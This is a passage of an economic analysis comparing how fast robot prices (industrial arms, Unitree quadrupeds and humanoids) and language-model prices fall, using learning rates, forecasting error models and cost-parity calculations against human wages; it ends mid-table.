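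To deal with both problems, the federation once built a price index from the list prices of specific models. Five multinational manufacturers each reported on two models a year. Unadjusted prices fell by 40 to 60% between 1990 and 2005, depending on the country. Adjusted for quality, a robot in 2005 cost less than a quarter of what it would have in 1990, a fall of at least 9% a year.

The adjusted index is the closest available measure of the price of a robot with fixed capabilities, but it relies on the strong assumption that costs rise in proportion to any improvement in performance. The federation measured performance by how much weight the arms could carry and how far, fast and accurately they moved. Some buyers would have had no use for the extra speed or accuracy. The federation also used the price of ordinary computers to adjust for better control units, which made the overall decline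 larger. *Robots at Work* (2018), an economic study of robots and productivity by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, uses the same index, so its quality-adjusted series is not independent evidence.

### ARK Invest's forecast for 2025

The investment firm ARK Invest has claimed a far higher rate of progress. Korus (2017) wrote in the firm's article *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* that the cost of industrial robots had fallen by about 50% with each doubling of cumulative production. The article, which ARK updated in January 2019, predicted that an industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025 and that 3.4 million robots would be sold that year, up from about 380,000 in 2017.

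The Boston Consulting Group expected a price of about $24,000 in 2025 because it thought the cost of materials would keep prices from falling much further. Korus replied that 3D printing could reduce the use and weight of materials by up to 75%.

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, a sixth of ARK's sales forecast. This does not by itself disprove the 50% learning rate, because ARK's reasoning was partly circular. ARK expected low prices to greatly increase sales, and the resulting doublings of production to lower prices. With fewer sales, prices would have been higher than forecast even if the learning rate was correct.

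Korus, of ARK, wrote that robot prices had dropped by roughly half in the previous decade. The data of Jurkat and colleagues come close to this only for China, where average prices fell by 44% between 2007 and 2017. Over the same period, average prices fell by 13% in North America and 9% in South Korea, and rose by 23% in Germany.

The forecast that prices would fall to $11,000 by 2025 was probably wrong too. Jurkat and colleagues' data end in 2019, when South Korea had the lowest average price of the countries covered, $21,700. To meet the forecast, Korean prices would have had to fall by about 11% a year, five times as fast as they had since 1993. Strong competition among Chinese manufacturers could have made prices fall faster, but a drop that steep in every major market seems unlikely.

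### Robot dogs

Four-legged robots have fallen in price much faster than robot arms. Chinese manufacturers now undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90%, according to Denain and Rivière, and entry-level models cost about $1,600. This compares different companies' machines, though, and a $1,600 robot dog can't replace one that inspects power stations.

Unitree, the Chinese market leader, provides a better price series. Its cheapest quadruped cost 16,000 yuan in 2021 and 9,997 yuan (about $1,400) in 2023, according to a teaching case by the China Management Case-Sharing Center (中国管理案例共享中心). The entry price fell about 21% a year over that period and has apparently changed little since.

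Unitree's average quadruped price fell more slowly. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports an average of 38,600 yuan in 2022, and KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* gives 27,200 yuan for the first nine months of 2025, a fall of roughly 11% a year. Costs have been falling faster. Unitree's gross margin on quadrupeds rose from 43.71% in 2023 to 56.72% in 2025, according to 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*. KrASIA puts the latest fall in the average price at 15.8%, which, together with the wider margin, implies that the cost of making each robot fell by about a quarter. Unitree's finance director credits improved production methods and, as sales grew, cheaper purchasing.

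### Why humanoid prices fell faster than costs

Unitree's humanoids show the reverse. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) takes these prices and production costs from the company's prospectus, except for the 2024 cost, which follows from that year's gross margin of 69.26%:

| | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 593,000 yuan | 260,000 yuan | 167,000 yuan |
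| Average production cost | 73,200 yuan | about 80,000 yuan | 62,200 yuan |

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72%, while the average cost of making them fell by only 15%. In 2023, Unitree charged about eight times what a humanoid cost to make, and most of the later price cut came from reducing that margin. A similar premium on new capabilities may explain why language models get cheaper fastest soon after their release. Unitree cannot cut its average price by another 72% through margin alone, because selling at cost would lower it by 63%, and any further cut would require lower costs.

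Even the 15% is hard to interpret, because the robots changed. Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023, all full-size H1s, and then introduced the smaller G1, which costs less to make. The cost of the same robot may therefore not have fallen.

Press reports can make the same mistake with a single product. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) said in June that Unitree had cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan. But *宇树R1人形机器人开放现货销售，起售价2.99万元* (王, 2026) found that the lower price was for a version called the R1 Air and that the standard R1 still cost 39,900 yuan. The Air had been on sale at 29,900 yuan for months, according to Yicai's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

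Estimates of what a humanoid costs to build differ for the same reason. McKinsey puts the parts at $30,000 to $150,000 and says a common long-term target is less than $20,000. Unitree's average production cost is already about $9,000, but the company makes more than 90% of its core components itself and sells many small robots. McKinsey's range seems to describe larger and more capable ones.

### What the cheapest humanoids cannot do

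Buyers could choose from several low-priced humanoids in 2026:

| Robot | Maker | Starting price |
|---|---|---|
| Bumi | Noetix | 9,998 yuan (about $1,500) |
| R1, dual-arm version | Unitree | 26,900 yuan (about $4,000) |
| R1 Air | Unitree | 29,900 yuan (about $4,300) |
| K1 | Booster | 29,900 yuan (about $4,300) |
| G1 | Unitree | 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) |
| T1 | Astribot | 89,900 yuan (about $13,000) |
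| NEO | 1X | $20,000 |

The R1's low price comes with limits on size, battery life and hands. PCWPlus' *Megérkezett Magyarországra a Unitree új humanoid robotja, 4 millió forint körül indul* reports that the robot is 123 centimetres tall, weighs 29 kilograms and runs for about an hour on its battery. Hands are optional and available only on the developer version. The Hungarian distributor offers the R1 for programming, teaching and shows, starting at 3.99 million forint including tax, more than twice the price in China.

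The American company 1X sells its household robot NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, points out that NEO relies on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. The purchase price therefore leaves out part of the cost of the work, because someone also has to pay the operator.

Larger humanoids remain expensive. Leju's Kuavo series sold for an average of 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) in 2025, even after falling nearly 26% in a year. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) says that most humanoids today are either research and display models or early workers in factories and warehouses. The prices of research and display models are weak evidence about when robots will be cheap enough to replace workers.

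Roland Berger expects an entry-level humanoid, 120 to 140 centimetres tall, to cost $8,000 to $10,000 in 2035. The R1 is about that size and already costs half as much. But the forecast is for a robot that has hands and can do simple service work, so the R1's price does not prove the forecast too high.

The cost of a robot also depends on how long its parts last. Roland Berger reports that advanced robot hands last less than a year in heavy use. In its model for 2035, the hands of an advanced humanoid cost $1,400 and the other components about $9,600. If the hands still wore out every year, a robot that worked for five years would need $7,000 worth of them. Hands that were more expensive but lasted longer could easily cost less over the robot's life.

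### Is there an experience curve for robots?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI could change the world, looked for an experience curve for robots and concluded that no trustworthy data exist. Its note borrows figures from other sectors instead. Here they are with the learning rates they correspond to:

| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Learning rate |
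|---|---|---|
| Hardware industries | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Chemical industries | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Energy industries | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| The whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Industrial robots, according to ARK | 1 | 50% |

Forethought thinks that cumulative production of robots will probably need to double between one and five times to halve their cost, which is a learning rate (the fall in cost per doubling) of 13 to 50%. This range is so wide that it hardly limits a forecast. Manufacturers would need to raise cumulative production 8-fold at the fast end and about 33,000-fold at the slow end to cut a robot's cost to an eighth. The only learning rate Forethought lists for robots themselves is from ARK, and Forethought notes that ARK does not provide its raw data.

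Unitree's sales allow a rough check. The company sold 2,403 quadrupeds in 2022 and 33,294 from 2023 to 2025, according to Gasgoo and to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). If it had sold almost none before 2022, its average price fell by about 9% with each doubling of cumulative sales. If it had already sold about 2,400, the price fell by about 12% per doubling. Unitree's profit margin has grown, so the learning rate for its costs is probably higher and could be well within Forethought's range.

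The same calculation for Unitree's humanoids gives a fall of about 12% per doubling for prices and less than 2% for costs. Neither number is strong evidence, because the first five robots account for several of the doublings and the later robots were different models.

Forethought also guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. Industrial arms improved more slowly, with prices taking about seven years to halve between 1990 and 2005, even after the federation's generous adjustment for quality. Robots could improve faster now, partly because production of humanoids and quadrupeds is growing much faster than production of arms. But so far, the evidence that prices halve every year comes mostly from price drops that reflect shrinking profits and smaller machines.

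### The robot is only part of the bill

A factory that buys a robot arm also has to buy the equipment around it, which may include grippers, conveyors, safety fences, a computer and custom software. It also has to pay someone to make everything work together. Jurkat and colleagues report the federation's estimate that the arm makes up only about a third of the cost of the installed system.

Suppose a robot installation costs $150,000, including $50,000 for the arm. If the arm's price halves and nothing else changes, the total falls by only 17%, to $125,000. If the arm's price falls by 90%, the total is still $105,000. Applying a learning rate for arms to the whole installation would therefore greatly overstate how fast its cost falls.

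Humanoids might avoid some of these extra costs because they can in principle use the same doors, shelves and tools as people, so a company would not have to rebuild its workplace around them. But their software would have to work in a new building without weeks of adjustment, and Roland Berger estimates that the software and supply chain are three to five years behind the hardware.

Better AI could also make ordinary arms cheaper to install. Korus expected future robots to need little or no human programming and to work safely without cages. In the example above, halving the cost of everything except the arm would save $50,000, which is the price of the arm itself.

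## Can a robot's learning rate be compared with a language model's yearly price fall?

A robot's learning rate is the fall in its cost each time production doubles, whereas the 13-fold fall in AI prices is per year. The learning rate can be converted into a yearly fall using the growth rate of robot production.

### Converting doublings into years

If cumulative production doubles d times a year, costs change each year by a factor of

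(1 − learning rate)^d

With a learning rate of 20%, costs fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. If production doubles twice a year, costs fall by 36% a year (0.8² = 0.64). If it doubles only once in ten years, they fall by about 2% a year (0.8^0.1 ≈ 0.98).

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type manufacturers had made in 2025 and how quickly annual production had been doubling since 2022. The table converts those doubling times into yearly cost falls, using a 20% learning rate and the two ends of Forethought's 13–50% range for robots:

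| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly fall at 13% | Yearly fall at 20% | Yearly fall at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 24% | 36% | 75% |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months | 15% | 23% | 56% |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 5% | 8% | 22% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| Arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 2% | 3% | 8% |

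How fast a robot gets cheaper depends as much on the growth of production as on the learning rate. Humanoids with the lowest learning rate in the table would still get cheaper three times as fast as robot arms with the highest.

For other products too, a high learning rate does not always mean a fast yearly fall in price. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, wind turbines and isopropyl alcohol both got about 4% cheaper a year, but their learning rates were roughly 5% and 69%. Cumulative production of turbines grew by more than 40% a year, and that of the alcohol by only 2%. Rocket launches also have a high learning rate, 21.2%, but a slow yearly fall, which Terzi and Nicoli put at only 2.9%.

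The formula requires the growth rate of cumulative production, but Denain and Rivière's doubling times are for annual production. Nagy and colleagues note that the two grow at the same rate when production grows exponentially. Using annual growth in place of cumulative growth is a rougher approximation for arms than for quadrupeds, because arm production went through a long plateau before China's factories set off new growth in the 2010s.

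The 20% learning rate is an assumption too. It is the rate Wright found for aircraft, according to Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew's *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"* (2017). Unitree's recent costs fit it, though they cover only one company and one year. The company's cost of making a quadruped fell by about a quarter in the latest year, which corresponds to a learning rate of 21% if its cumulative output doubles every ten months.

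The humanoid row is the least reliable. Denain and Rivière warn that the six-month doubling time comes from a tiny, anomalous base, since going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, which may be a poor guide to demand for robots that do useful work. If the trend continued until 2031, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids that year. In one scenario, Denain and Rivière assume that production will be doubling only about every nine months by the end of 2027, which would make the yearly fall in cost 26% instead of 36%.

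### Running the formula backwards for AI

The same formula can convert the yearly fall in language model prices into something that looks like a learning rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run models that work as agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, which is 2.2 doublings. If prices fell 13-fold over the same period, each doubling of capacity cut them by 69%, which would be the learning rate.

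This learning rate depends heavily on what counts as production. It rises to 84% if production means raw computing capacity, which grew only 2.6-fold. Counting answers instead lowers it, because better algorithms cut costs about 3-fold a year, so the same chip can answer roughly three times as many questions of a given difficulty. If all the capacity went to such questions, the number of answers would grow about 14-fold a year and the learning rate would be 49%.

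A bigger problem is that a learning curve with production as its only variable attributes every saving from research to production, as *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains. The paper describes a two-factor model as a remedy, with one learning rate for production and another for research. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the fall in AI prices comes from better algorithms, so there is no reason to expect the price of an answer to fall by 69% just because people ask chatbots twice as many questions next year. The price might even rise, because chips are in short supply.

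Use and research are partly linked, since customers' payments help fund research. Lafond and colleagues cite an argument that companies invest more in research when they expect to produce more, which would make production appear to directly cause savings that actually came from research. Still, the 69% figure is too rough to use for forecasting. It makes more sense to convert robots' learning rates into yearly price falls than AI's yearly price fall into a learning rate.

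### AI beside other technologies

Roodman and Bye compare the 13-fold fall with the price histories of four other technologies. They write that AI is getting cheaper 4 times faster than DNA sequencing, 6 times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity did in the century up to 1973.

The ratios appear to compare logarithmic rates, or equivalently how long each technology takes to get 13 times cheaper, which is one year for AI and 18 years for batteries. Batteries therefore get about 13% cheaper a year, since 13^(−1/18) is 0.87. The ratios cannot come from dividing the yearly factors, because 13 ÷ 18 is less than 1, which would mean that batteries became more expensive.

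One could also divide the percentages, 92% by 18, and conclude that batteries get 5% cheaper a year. Other data favour the logarithmic reading. It implies that computing gets 35% cheaper a year, fairly close to the 30% that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, while dividing the percentages gives 15%. For DNA sequencing, the logarithmic reading gives 47% and division gives 23%; Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured a fall of about 57% a year.

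Robots can go on the same scale:

| Technology | Fall per year | Years to get 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, fixed capability | 92% | 1 |
| DNA sequencing | 47% | 4 |
| Lidar, by Hesai's revenue per unit | 40% | 5 |
| Humanoids, at a 20% learning rate | 36% | 6 |
| Computing | 35% | 6 |
| Quadrupeds, at a 20% learning rate | 23% | 10 |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 18 |
| Industrial arms 1990–2005, adjusted for quality | at least 9% | under 28 |
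| Electricity, to 1973 | 5% | 54 |
| Industrial arms, at a 20% learning rate | 3% | 94 |

Even if AI prices fall only 5-fold a year, the low end of the plausible range, humanoid prices would take more than three and a half years to fall as much. That calculation already accounts for humanoids' unusually fast growth.

### What each price holds fixed

The table still mixes two kinds of price. The AI figure is for a fixed level of capability, whichever product provides it. Robot prices are usually for a product, such as the average humanoid a company sells, whose capability changes over time.

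The price per unit and the price for a given level of performance can move in opposite directions for the same technology. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. The price of a given amount of computation therefore fell about 37-fold, even though the price of a top chip rose.

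Learning curves for ordinary products have the same weakness. Dosi and his co-authors studied Indian manufacturers from 1988 to 2012 and found quite a few products whose prices rose as companies made more of them. They suspect the products had improved. Wright avoided this problem in 1936 because, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, he considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design.

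Farmer and Lafond describe finding units that keep their meaning over time as a ubiquitous problem in forecasting. This is easy for electricity, because a kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever power station made it, but hard for televisions, because modern sets are so much better than old ones.

For robots, the closest equivalent to a kilowatt-hour would be a finished task, such as folding a towel. Each year's fixed-capability price would be the lowest cost per towel among available machines that meet a set standard, say folding 99% of towels neatly. The cheapest machine could be a humanoid, an arm or a purpose-built folding machine. The cost would have to include installation, electricity, repairs and the wages of anyone who helps the machine or refolds towels it folded badly.

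Suppose a $20,000 robot folds 10 towels an hour and lasts 20,000 hours. It folds 200,000 towels, so the hardware costs 10 cents a towel. A later model costs $30,000, lasts as long and folds 40 towels an hour, so its hardware costs 3.75 cents a towel. The hardware cost per towel has fallen by more than 60%, even though the robot's price has risen by 50%.

Software could lower this price without anyone building a new robot. If an update doubled the speed of the first machine, its hardware cost per towel would immediately halve in every laundry that owned one. For a while, the price of some robot work could fall almost as fast as the price of language models. But the gains would end when the robot reached the top speed of its motors, and after that the price would depend on the hardware again.

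No such price exists until a machine first meets the standard, so the series could not yet begin for many household tasks. Even the robot federation's quality-adjusted index tracks how well robot arms perform, not the work they finish. If robots are becoming more capable, their prices understate how fast robot work is getting cheaper, though Unitree's shift toward selling smaller humanoids has the opposite effect.

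### How well the curves forecast

A yearly fall is useful for forecasting only if it continues. In Nagy and colleagues' test of forecasting rules, the differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between the rules. This suggests that for robots, the choice between assuming a fixed fall per doubling and a fixed fall per year matters less than whether robot costs behave like those of solar panels or coal plants.

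Nagy and colleagues also tried a rule that combined cumulative production with time. It fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. A more detailed formula for robot costs could easily fail in the same way, especially with only a few years of data.

Farmer and Lafond measured how large the errors are. They hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, basing each forecast on the five most recent yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

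K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used, and K is how much the yearly change typically varies around its average. The first term under the root grows because random shocks accumulate. The second grows because the forecaster has only an estimate of the trend, and any mistake in it gets multiplied by time.

They also found that K is larger for technologies that improve faster. For a product that gets 36% cheaper a year, like the humanoids in the table, their data suggest a K of about 0.3. If such a robot costs $10,000 today, its forecast price in five years is about $1,100. When the forecast is based on five past changes, the typical error is a factor of 2.6, so the real price has roughly a one-in-three chance of being below $400 or above $2,800. The true range is probably wider, because years of fast and slow improvement tend to cluster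 in the data.

AI prices should be even harder to predict. Farmer and Lafond's two fitted lines, extended to a 13-fold yearly fall, give typical one-year deviations of 2.7-fold and 7-fold. A 13-fold fall is far outside their data, in which DNA sequencing costs fell fastest, but the estimates fit the sudden drop in costs on FrontierMath.

These tests make forecasting look somewhat easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen. The results therefore show how well a decline continues once it is established, and the cost of a new type of robot may not have started to fall. When Lafond and colleagues tested the experience curve, they used the true figures for later production. Someone forecasting robot costs has to guess future production, which is partly why ARK's prediction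 for industrial arms was wrong.

The choice between a fall per doubling and a fall per year will matter more once production growth slows. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the yearly trend continues, but $12–15 if costs follow the experience curve and production grows more slowly. They say the best forecasting method is still an open question. Growth in humanoid production could slow much sooner, because production can't keep quadrupling every year for long.

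### Learning rates change

A learning rate can change over time. Terzi and Nicoli found that launch costs fell by 17% per doubling during the Cold War and by about 44% per doubling afterwards. At two doublings a year, the first rate would make a humanoid 31% cheaper each year, and the second would make it 69% cheaper.

In *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory studied eight energy-related technologies, including fluorescent lamps and home solar systems. In five of them, costs at some point began to fall faster with each doubling of cumulative production. The researchers link these changes to government standards and incentives, but the correlation doesn't rule out other causes.

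Learning can also slow down because a system's parts improve at different rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that since 1990 the price of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen. One plausible reason is that the larger turbines that made wind power cheaper are also harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, and Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

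The cost of installed robot arms could follow the same path as that of wind farms. The arm makes up only about a third of the installed cost, so if fitting it into a factory never gets cheaper, the learning rate of the whole system will shrink towards zero even if the arm's own learning rate stays the same.

### Does making more robots lower their cost?

A good fit to an experience curve does not prove that production lowers costs, partly because general technical progress makes many products cheaper at once. The best estimate of how much production itself contributes comes from the wartime study mentioned earlier, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020). It collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity, and cost data on more than 500 American military products. Wartime production rose steeply and then fell, which helped separate the effect of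 experience from that of time.

Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. The hours per B-17 bomber had risen when Boeing cut production, but this was not a general pattern in the wider data. Across the products, accumulated experience and a trend over time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

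If the same split applied to a humanoid that gets 36% cheaper a year, its cost would still fall by about 20% a year (√0.64 = 0.8) after sales had dropped so low that cumulative production had almost stopped growing. Much of that 20% would come from other industries, such as car makers, whose orders are making lidar cheaper. The rest of the 36% decline would depend on people buying humanoids.

The even split is only an average. Some military products got much cheaper as manufacturers gained experience and others hardly got cheaper at all, so a government that subsidised early robots could not be sure how much cheaper later ones would be.

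## How long does it take before the machine costs less than the worker?

Suppose a machine can do a task to the required standard but costs more than a worker. If its cost falls by the same percentage every year, the wait until cost parity is

wait in years = ln(machine's cost ÷ worker's cost) ÷ r

where r is the yearly logarithmic rate of decline, −ln(1 − yearly fall). For a price that falls 36% a year, r is 0.45. For one that falls 13-fold a year, r is ln 13, or 2.56.

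The table applies this to language models and to robots with a 20% learning rate:

| Technology | Fall per year | Wait if the machine costs twice as much | Ten times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 13-fold | 0.3 years | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Humanoids | 36% | 1.6 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Quadrupeds | 23% | 2.7 years | 9 years | 18 years |
| Industrial arms | 2.7% | 25 years | 84 years | 168 years |

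A humanoid takes longer than a language model to become cheaper than a worker, and the delay grows with the initial cost gap. It takes little more than a year longer if both machines start at twice the worker's cost, and over eight years longer if they start at 100 times.

Uncertainty about how fast AI prices will fall makes little difference to this estimate. An AI system that costs ten times as much as a worker would match the worker's cost in about 17 months if prices fell 5-fold a year, and in about 9 months if they fell 20-fold.

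If wages rise 2% a year faster than inflation, r increases by ln 1.02, which shortens the industrial arm's wait from 84 years to 49 and the language model's by about three days. Lower wages delay parity. If the worker costs $5 an hour instead of $30, the wait is about four years longer for a humanoid and eight months longer for a language model.

For a new capability, the wait may be even shorter than the table suggests. Roodman and Bye give a rate of cost decline of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the pace slows steadily between those points, the natural logarithm of the total fall after t years is 4.32t − 0.69t², which reaches ln 10, a tenfold fall, after about 0.6 years. A tenfold gap that still exists when the capability is two years old would take another year and a half to close at 4.7-fold a year.

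### When AI is cheaper from the start

If a machine already costs less than a worker when it first does the task properly, there is no wait for cost parity. A forecaster therefore can't use how fast the machine's price falls to predict when parity will arrive.

In digital tasks, AI often seems to cost less than the worker soon after it becomes able to do the work. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI is typically far cheaper than people at the things it can already do, such as transcription, routine translation and writing short scripts. Within a year of models becoming good enough to classify the 10,000 scientific papers in Dichter's project, AI could do the job for several thousand dollars. A person who spent ten minutes on each paper would need about 1,700 hours, costing about $67,000 at $40 an hour.

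The answer is less clear for harder professional work. Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 non-physical professions. According to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*, GPT-5.5 passed 24% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.80 per task, and Claude Fable 5 passed 22% at $15.70. Including failed attempts, each pass cost about $16 with GPT-5.5 and $71 with Fable 5. Even $71 pays for less than two hours of work at $40 an hour, so AI was probably cheaper than a professional at many of the tasks it passed. But someone would have to identify the failed attempts, which were more than three-quarters of the total for both models.

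Other tests also suggest that capability limits digital AI more than price does. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, well enough for a paying client to accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 15.8% of projects to that standard, up from 2.5% when the index began. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

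Checking AI's work can also delay cost parity. The model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) includes human review in the cost of using AI. If each hour of replaced work needs v hours of review and correction, computing has to cost less than (1 − v) times the wage. With half an hour of review, computing that costs ten times the wage has to become 20 times cheaper instead of 10. If its price falls 13-fold a year, that takes 1.2 years instead of 0.9. If review takes as long as the work, AI never becomes cheaper than the worker, even if computing is free.

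### When building the system costs more than running it

Some AI systems cost little to run but a lot to set up. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as checking products for defects, and asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate a system would have to be. They compared the cost of building such a system and running it for five years with the wages it would save in firms of different sizes.

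Automation would have been cost-effective for only 23% of the wages paid for these tasks. The obstacle was the cost of building and maintaining the system, which came to $1.77 million for development and another $243,000 a year for maintenance, before any spending on data. The study put the rental of the computer that ran the system at only $0.34 an hour, about 1% of a $30 wage.

Over five years, those engineering costs have a present value of about $2.9 million. A bakery with five bakers would save about $64,000 in wages over the same period by automating its food checks, so the system would cost about 45 times what it saves. If the cost fell 22% a year, the rate that Svanberg and colleagues assumed for computing, the bakery would have to wait 15 years for the system to pay for itself. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the wait would be 18 months, but cheaper models would not reduce the cost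 of engineers at that rate.

The difference between the cost of a machine and the cost of a worker varies by employer, so the same task becomes worth automating at different times for different employers. Svanberg and colleagues found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise at a steady rate. In their simulation, which started in 2022, a 50% yearly fall in system costs would make half of the visual work worth automating by 2026. With a 10% yearly fall, the share would still be less than half in 2042.

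Sharing one system among many employers would make much more automation worthwhile than cutting costs at individual firms. If a single system did each task for the whole American economy, the share worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%. In a "bare-bones" case, where individual firms had free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share would reach only 49%. Some of the same researchers, writing for Brookings, therefore expect automation in two phases. Firms would first automate whatever is already worth automating, and progress would then slow until costs fell a lot or companies found new ways to sell AI. Falling prices help predict the timing only in the second phase.

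A later study by several of the same researchers, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), allows for partial automation, in which AI does some of a task and a person does the rest. It found that about 11% of the pay for visual tasks was worth replacing at the level of single firms, mostly through partial automation. With one system for the whole economy, the share was 99.6%. The two studies use different methods, so the drop from the earlier study's 23% to 11% does not show that automation became less attractive. In both studies, sharing a system across firms made much more of the pay worth replacing.

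General language models are already shared in this way. A developer trains a model once and sells access to thousands of firms, so each firm pays only a small part of the development cost. Svanberg and colleagues expected language systems to work across more settings than vision systems, but thought many firms would still have to adapt a model to their own products and records. Where a general model needs little adaptation, the studies' figures for shared systems are probably a better guide than those for single firms. Binder notes that AI is also taking over programming at the leading AI companies, so the engineering could get cheaper faster than either study assumed.

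### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot cannot be shared like a language model, because it can only be in one place at a time. Its cost has to be spread over the hours it works. A simple model of the cost of replacing one hour of human work is

(robot's price ÷ hours in its working life + supervisor's hourly cost ÷ robots per supervisor) ÷ speed

where speed is a fraction of human speed. The following inputs are assumptions for illustration. A robot costs $100,000 and lasts three years, working 5,000 hours a year, so the hardware costs $6.67 an hour. A supervisor who costs $40 an hour looks after four robots, which adds $10. Each robot works at 40% of human speed, so it needs two and a half hours to do what a person does in one. An hour's worth of human work therefore costs about $42.

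Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change | Cost of one hour's worth of human work |
|---|---|
| No change | $42 |
| The robot costs half as much | $33 |
| The robot is free | $25 |
| The robot works twice as fast | $21 |
| One supervisor looks after 50 robots | $19 |

Doubling the robot's speed saves more than cutting its price to zero, because it spreads both the robot's cost and its supervisor's wage over more work. A lower price doesn't reduce the supervision the robot needs.

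If a human worker costs $30 an hour and only the robot's price changes, its hardware cost has to fall from $6.67 to $2 an hour for the robot to match the worker's cost. That would take under three years if the hardware cost fell 36% a year, but more than 11 years if it fell roughly 10% a year, the pace Bain forecasts for a humanoid's parts. Doubling the robot's speed, or having one person supervise 50 robots, would make the costs equal immediately.

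The model leaves out installation, electricity and repairs, and repairs could be expensive. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* allows a third of the robot's price each year for maintenance. Including this raises the cost in the first row from $42 to about $58.

A more detailed estimate by the roboticist Holson also depends heavily on speed. *Humanoid Robots* assumes a $60,000 robot that lasts three years, or $20,000 a year. Servicing adds $4,000 a year and supervision $2,000, for a total of $26,000. A worker paid $30 an hour for the same single shift, six days a week, costs about $75,000 a year, so the robot looks like an excellent investment.

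Holson then makes two corrections. The robot is idle 15% of the time, because it cannot switch to other jobs when its main one runs out, and it takes three times as long as a person to do the work. With these corrections, it replaces only about $21,000 of labour a year and loses the company $5,000. By these figures, it would break even at about 41% of human speed.

When Holson wrote, it was optimistic to assume that a robot would take only three times as long as a person. One robot took 45 seconds to put a shirt on a hanger, which a person could probably do in under three seconds. Another, which Holson's former team had trained to wipe tables, took 45 seconds to wipe a table that a person wiped better in 4.5 seconds. These examples date from 2024 or earlier and the technology has improved since, so they are better evidence that speed matters than of how fast robots are today.

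The cost of supervision is just as uncertain. Holson assumes one remote operator can look after 50 robots, which requires the robots to detect when they need help. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop*, also thinks one person can supervise 50 or more, but is the technology chief of a company that has built its products around this kind of supervision. At the other extreme, a robot that needs its own full-time operator can save money only if it lets the operator do more work than they could by hand, or if the operator earns much less than the worker it replaces.

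### Cheaper computing helps only once

Robots need AI too, so the falling price of AI makes them cheaper to run. Suppose computing makes up 20% of the cost of a robot's work and falls 13-fold a year, while the other 80% falls 10% a year:

| | Computing | Everything else | Total | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20.00 | $80.00 | $100.00 | |
| After 1 year | $1.54 | $72.00 | $73.54 | 26% |
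| After 2 years | $0.12 | $64.80 | $64.92 | 12% |
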